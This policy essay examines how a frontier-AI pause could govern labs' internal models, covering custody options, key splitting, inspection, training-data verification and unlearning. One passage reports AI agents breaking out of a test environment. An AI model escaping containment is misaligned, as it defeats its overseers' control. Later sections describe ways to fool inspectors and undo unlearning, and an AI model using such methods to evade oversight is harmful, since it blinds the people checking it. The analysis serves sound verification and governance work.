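Large groups of chips would have to be in monitored facilities, but a group equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would not. Those 16 processors cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the largest K2-Horizon model takes up 758 gigabytes. Someone with a copy of an internal model that size could therefore run it in an unmonitored room without breaking the chip rules.

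Using an internal model to plan a frontier run could still be illegal. The draft bans research into better training methods, and it bans helping such research by teaching or by "providing controlled tools". An internal model that taught a new team to stabilize its runs might count as a controlled tool, though the draft doesn't define the term. Enforcement would be difficult, because the drafters consider new training much easier to detect than an existing model doing forbidden research. When they wrote the draft, existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to that research, but they accept that models able to automate AI development would also need controls on their use. OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra as equal to a mid-career research engineer, so the draft probably needs such controls already.

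In July 2026, lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* counts more than 1,290 signatures, including those of Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter is a single sentence and does not cover existing models.

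In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. Anthropic has adopted a small version of this limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait could grow.

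This rule only briefly restricts what a lab does with a finished model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes, for argument's sake, that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a dangerous level. Six waits would add 84 days in total. The rule might not cover an internal model at all. If a lab trained last year's model on company records, the model would become far more useful to the lab's own researchers but might not advance the frontier in general.

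Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Once a model's 14 days are over, neither measure would stop staff from using the model to plan that pretraining run. But Amodei's plan would place outside evaluators inside labs with the same kind of access as employees, so they could find out that an internal model exists.

Pachocki proposes that labs agree on log-perplexity as a shared measure of progress, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who hopes this will lead to "common limits". Such a limit would cap how well new base models predict text, but it would not restrict who may keep, run or copy the models labs already have. A lab could add its records to an internal model in post-training without affecting the base model's score. If it added them in pretraining, the model could reach the limit without being any more capable in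 general.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes its new regulator in the Commerce Department, which could evaluate advanced models, block dangerous ones and limit how fast capabilities grow. Government evaluators would work inside the companies. The regulator could use these powers on an internal model it judged dangerous, but they don't determine who holds the model's weights. Senator Adam Schiff's rival MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the requirement wouldn't apply to internal models, which labs never release.

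| Proposal | Keep the model? | Run it? | Train it on new records? | Copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Yes | Yes, but not for banned research | Yes, within limits | No specific rule |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Amodei's plan | Yes | Yes, with a wait before some research | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Log-perplexity limits | Not covered | Not covered | Limited in pretraining only | Not covered |
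| SAFE AI Act draft | Unless the regulator blocks it | Unless the regulator blocks it | Possibly limited | No specific rule |

### Six arrangements

A pause agreement that addressed internal models could leave them with the labs, give them to someone else or require their deletion. The ratings below are rough judgments and assume that labs can keep running their general models.

| Arrangement | Orderly restart | Limits on secret resumption | Protection of trade secrets | Services and safety work | Even treatment of parties |
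|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps using it | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |
| Lab keeps it sealed | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Independent custodian holds it | Good | Fair to good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Government holds it | Fair | Good against labs, poor against that government | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| International body holds it | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Lab deletes it | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |

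The MIRI draft and Amodei's plan would both allow **continued use by the lab**. The best argument for this is that a pause is meant to give safety researchers time. To find out why a model deceives its users, they may need to know what went into its training and which problems the team patched, and an internal model could help them. Continued use would also keep the model useful for a restart, because people who use a model every day learn when to distrust it. Unfortunately, the same questions can serve both safety research and planning for the next run, such as why the last run became unstable.

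OpenAI has already paused its own model training briefly. Altman said the company was forced to do so after its agents broke out of a test environment in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI released new models that autumn, so it evidently resumed without much trouble. A company that stops itself for a short time has no need to give up its weights, but a five-year halt between rivals who don't trust each other is much harder to arrange if each keeps its weights.

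A lab could instead **seal the model**, keeping an encrypted copy that nobody can run. Nobody appears to have proposed this for internal models. The lab wouldn't have to hand its secrets to anyone, and it could unseal the model when the pause ends. The disruption to ordinary work may be tolerable, since services would keep running. Judging by Google's trial, developers who went back to ordinary Gemini would need about 30% more conversational iterations.

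A seal that the lab can break by itself isn't worth much to its rivals. The lab could solve this by splitting the encryption key, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. Choose a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

$$y = 7 + 3x$$

and give the lab the point (1, 10), a custodian the point (2, 13) and a government the point (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key. One party alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, but the idea is the same. Splitting the key protects only the encrypted copy, so an engineer who had copied the weights the week before could ignore it.

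**An independent custodian** would be most useful if the lab might not survive the pause. Five years is a long time for an AI company, and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor shows how quickly a firm's records can end up with a new owner. Software customers face a similar problem, and many pay an escrow company to hold a supplier's source code and release it if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI custodian could likewise hold the weights and release them only when the pause lawfully ends. Nobody seems to have proposed this for internal models either. The custodian would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, and few organizations could keep them out, so it should hold an encrypted copy and only part of the key.

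Liability might persuade a lab to accept a custodian. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. If a violator stole an internal model and used it to resume training, people harmed as a result might sue the lab for failing to take reasonable care. Handing the weights to a custodian would reduce that risk.

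**A government** has secure facilities and can prosecute people who break the rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which the MIRI draft cites, is an American precedent for public control of private technical knowledge. It restricted information about atomic weapons from the moment someone created it, even at a private company. In the June 2026 shutdown, though, the Commerce Department controlled access to Anthropic's models without taking the weights. If the government took an internal model, it would probably owe the lab compensation under the Constitution, and a court would have to put a price on years of trade secrets. None of the five proposals calls for government custody. The main objection is that the government could restart training in secret, so China would have little reason to trust a pause during which Washington held copies of every American lab's know-how.

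That objection is the best reason to prefer **an international body**. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body could ask for copies of models at any point in a training run that it monitors, including the finished model. This power applies to monitored training and isn't a plan for storing old models. Oddly, a lab could therefore keep its internal model private by leaving it alone, but might have to hand over a copy if it got approval for a substantial update.

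A closer parallel is the International Atomic Energy Agency's bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. The agency can supply this uranium to countries that meet its conditions if their normal supply fails. A similar bank could hold sealed models and return each one to its lab after the pause. But a model, unlike uranium, can reveal its lab's methods to any staff member who can query it. The bank could also deadlock if it followed the rule in the MIRI draft, which would require the United States and China to agree on every major decision. Either country could then prevent a restart by refusing to open the bank.

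**Deletion** would prevent anyone from stealing, misusing or arguing over the weights. It would also suit people who hope the pause will become permanent. None of the five proposals requires it, but there is precedent in arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the MIRI draft mentions, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Unlike a warship, though, a model can be copied to a hard drive before it is destroyed. If one lab kept a copy and the rest complied, that lab would have the only surviving model of this kind.

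Deletion would also conflict with Anthropic's November 2025 commitment to preserve the weights of its public models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights makes a restart easier, but Anthropic made the commitment partly out of concern for its models' possible welfare and not as a plan for a pause.

If everyone expects the pause to end, the most promising arrangement is probably for the lab to seal the model and for a second party to hold a share of the key, without which nobody can open it. This preserves the model and exposes very few secrets. How much it helps prevent a secret restart depends on what else the lab has.

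### A sealed model and an open archive

Suppose a lab seals its internal model on the first day of a pause and destroys all unencrypted copies. It keeps its archive, which includes 100,000 post-mortems. It also keeps a capable general model, because its customers use it every day. That model has never been trained on the archive.

Sealing the internal model prevents a thief from getting an easily copied digest of the lab's experience by taking one set of files. Staff also lose access to the patterns the model had found across incidents and to whatever it had learned from records that no longer exist. The lab still has a copy of the model from a known date, ready for a lawful restart.

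But the general model can read the archive. Reading takes about two calculations per parameter per token, so a one-trillion-parameter model would need

$$2 \times 10^{12} \times 2 \times 10^{8} = 4 \times 10^{20} \text{ calculations}$$

to get through all 200 million tokens of post-mortems. The MIRI draft estimates that 16 H100s can do 10²² calculations in 7.3 days. At that rate, the reading would take about seven hours on a cluster small enough to need no monitoring, and the staff could soon have a written digest to use in place of the sealed model.

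Nvidia's small experiment gives a rough idea of how much engineers would lose if a trained model were sealed. Retrieval alone provided 53% of the improvement that retrieval and training provided together, so Nvidia's engineers would have lost a little under half of that improvement. The loss would probably be smaller with today's general models.

The lab could also build a replacement. Training the general model on the 200 million tokens would take 1.2 × 10²¹ calculations, below the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. The training would need more memory than those 16 processors have, unless the lab adjusted only a small number of added weights, a common way to save memory. The lab could therefore fairly easily get around a rule that sealed the internal model but didn't restrict further training on the same records.

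A stricter agreement could seal the archive as well as the model. However, engineers need parts of the archive to keep existing services running, and some of those records could also help with training. For example, a report about a memory fault might help someone repair a service or stabilize a training run. The lab could seal its experiment logs, training configurations and post-mortems, leave the rest open, and require a written reason whenever someone needed a sealed file. This would be tedious, but it would do more to prevent a secret restart than sealing the model alone.

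Over five years, as the lab deleted old records and its engineers left, the sealed model would become more valuable for a lawful restart and more attractive to thieves.

### What inspectors would need

Inspectors would first need an inventory of every copy of the model. A lab can compute a hash for each file, a short code based on the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so inspectors can compare hashes to confirm that a sealed copy hasn't changed since they last saw it.

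A hash can't identify disguised copies, because changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. A lab could also store the model at lower precision. At four bits per parameter, a one-trillion-parameter model takes up only 500 gigabytes and may work nearly as well. Before sealing the internal model, the lab could also have trained a smaller model on its answers. The inventory would have to list backups, compressed versions and models that learned from the original, and inspectors could never be certain that it was complete.

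Whoever holds the models could make unlisted copies less likely. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a RAND study, recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. Slow outgoing connections also help. If the system holding the K2-Horizon model could send out only ten megabits per second, a thief would need a week to copy the model over the network.

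People who worked on the model might know about other copies. The MIRI draft suggests enforcing its research bans by interviewing former AI researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in organizations that used to do AI research. It estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could realistically interview everyone in the smaller group.

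Inspectors would also need a reliable record of what each model trained on. The lab has to supply this record, so inspectors need a way to catch a false one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that a developer hand over its training data, code and a series of checkpoints. An inspector then chooses some segments of the training run, repeats them and checks whether each one leads from its first checkpoint to its last.

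Suppose a lab divides its training record into 1,000 stretches and hides its use of incident logs in 20 of them. An inspector who repeats 100 stretches at random has about an 88% chance of including at least one of those 20. However, repeating a tenth of a trillion-token update to a one-trillion-parameter model would take 6 × 10²³ calculations, six times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training, so the inspectors would need an exemption from the pause.

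If the lab's record is missing or suspicious, whoever is checking would have to test the model itself. The usual test is whether the model assigns a document a higher probability than expected for text that ordinary. Researchers score such a test by the chance that it ranks a document from the training data above one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

These tests work poorly on single documents, so an inspector should not accuse a lab on the basis of one incident log. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five of them on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most did barely better than guessing. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, used a method that needs much more compute because it trains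 many comparison models. It worked better, but still scored below 0.7 under realistic conditions, on models with up to one billion parameters. A test that scores 0.7 and wrongly flags 5% of the documents a lab didn't use would typically catch fewer than one in five of the documents it did use.

Testing a whole collection is much more promising, because many weak signals can add up. Take *n* logs that the lab may have used and *n* similar logs that it certainly didn't, and let *d* be the average gap between their scores, measured in standard deviations. If the logs are independent, the strength of the combined evidence is roughly

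$$z \approx d\sqrt{n/2}$$

A test that scores only 0.55 on single documents has a *d* of about 0.18. With 100 logs in each group, *z* is about 1.3, which could easily be chance, but with 1,000 it rises to about 4, which almost certainly isn't. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of this kind, which correctly separated training text from held-out text in parts of the Pile, a large public collection, without any false alarms.

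It is hard to find logs that are similar but certainly unused. Newer logs are unsuitable because they mention new tools and problems, and the model would predict them less accurately for that reason alone. Duan and colleagues found that differences in date can make a useless test look successful. A pause agreement could avoid this problem if labs began now to set aside a random 1% of each type of record and keep it out of all training.

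Labs could also plant markers in their incident logs to detect whether a model was trained on them. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that most such tests can't establish their false positive rate, but that tests using random markers can. A lab would generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random and add it to its logs. A model that wasn't trained on the logs would have a one in 1,000 chance of rating that string the most likely of the 1,000. The marker would have to appear in many logs, or the model might not retain it.

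All these methods work better against careless labs than against determined cheats. A cheat could remove the markers, or have another model rewrite each incident log before training. The internal model would then learn the lessons without training on the original wording, and a negative test would prove very little.

### Removing know-how from the weights

A lab might offer to remove its training know-how from an internal model and keep using the model. Researchers call this removal unlearning. Most methods train the model further until it stops giving the unwanted answers, but the information often stays in the weights.

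In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the others, which it couldn't have inferred from the retraining facts. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the facts left out of retraining. A violator could retrain an unlearned internal model the same way, using the few lessons a former engineer remembers, and might recover many that the engineer never knew.

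Unlearned information sometimes returns without any retraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after the researchers reduced the precision of the weights to four bits, which people routinely do to save memory. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them largely undid it.

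A stronger method is to take a model that no longer gives the unwanted answers, copy it, damage the copy's weights with random noise, and train the copy to imitate the original. The copy learns the original's visible behavior but little of its hidden knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can be as robust as retraining from scratch without the unwanted data, while using 60% to 80% of the computing. The models tested were small. For a model that took 10²⁶ calculations to train, even 60% would be 600 times the MIRI draft's post-training limit, so the lab would have to finish the process before the pause.

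Going back to an earlier checkpoint is simpler and more reliable. Google added its records to an existing version of Gemini, so it could delete Gemini for Google and still have a model that was never trained on those trillion tokens. A lab that mixed its records into pretraining from the beginning would have no checkpoint without them. Labs that think a pause is likely therefore have a reason to add internal records in a separate, later stage.

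*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests how hard it would be to teach a model the records later if it had never seen them. The researchers removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, the models had learned fairly little of it. If training know-how behaves in the same way, a lab that tried to replace its sealed model by training a general one on 200 million tokens of post-mortems might find that the new model had learned little from them. But the models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use the dangerous information when someone put it in their input, and a lab that still had its archive could put any post-mortem in a general model's input.
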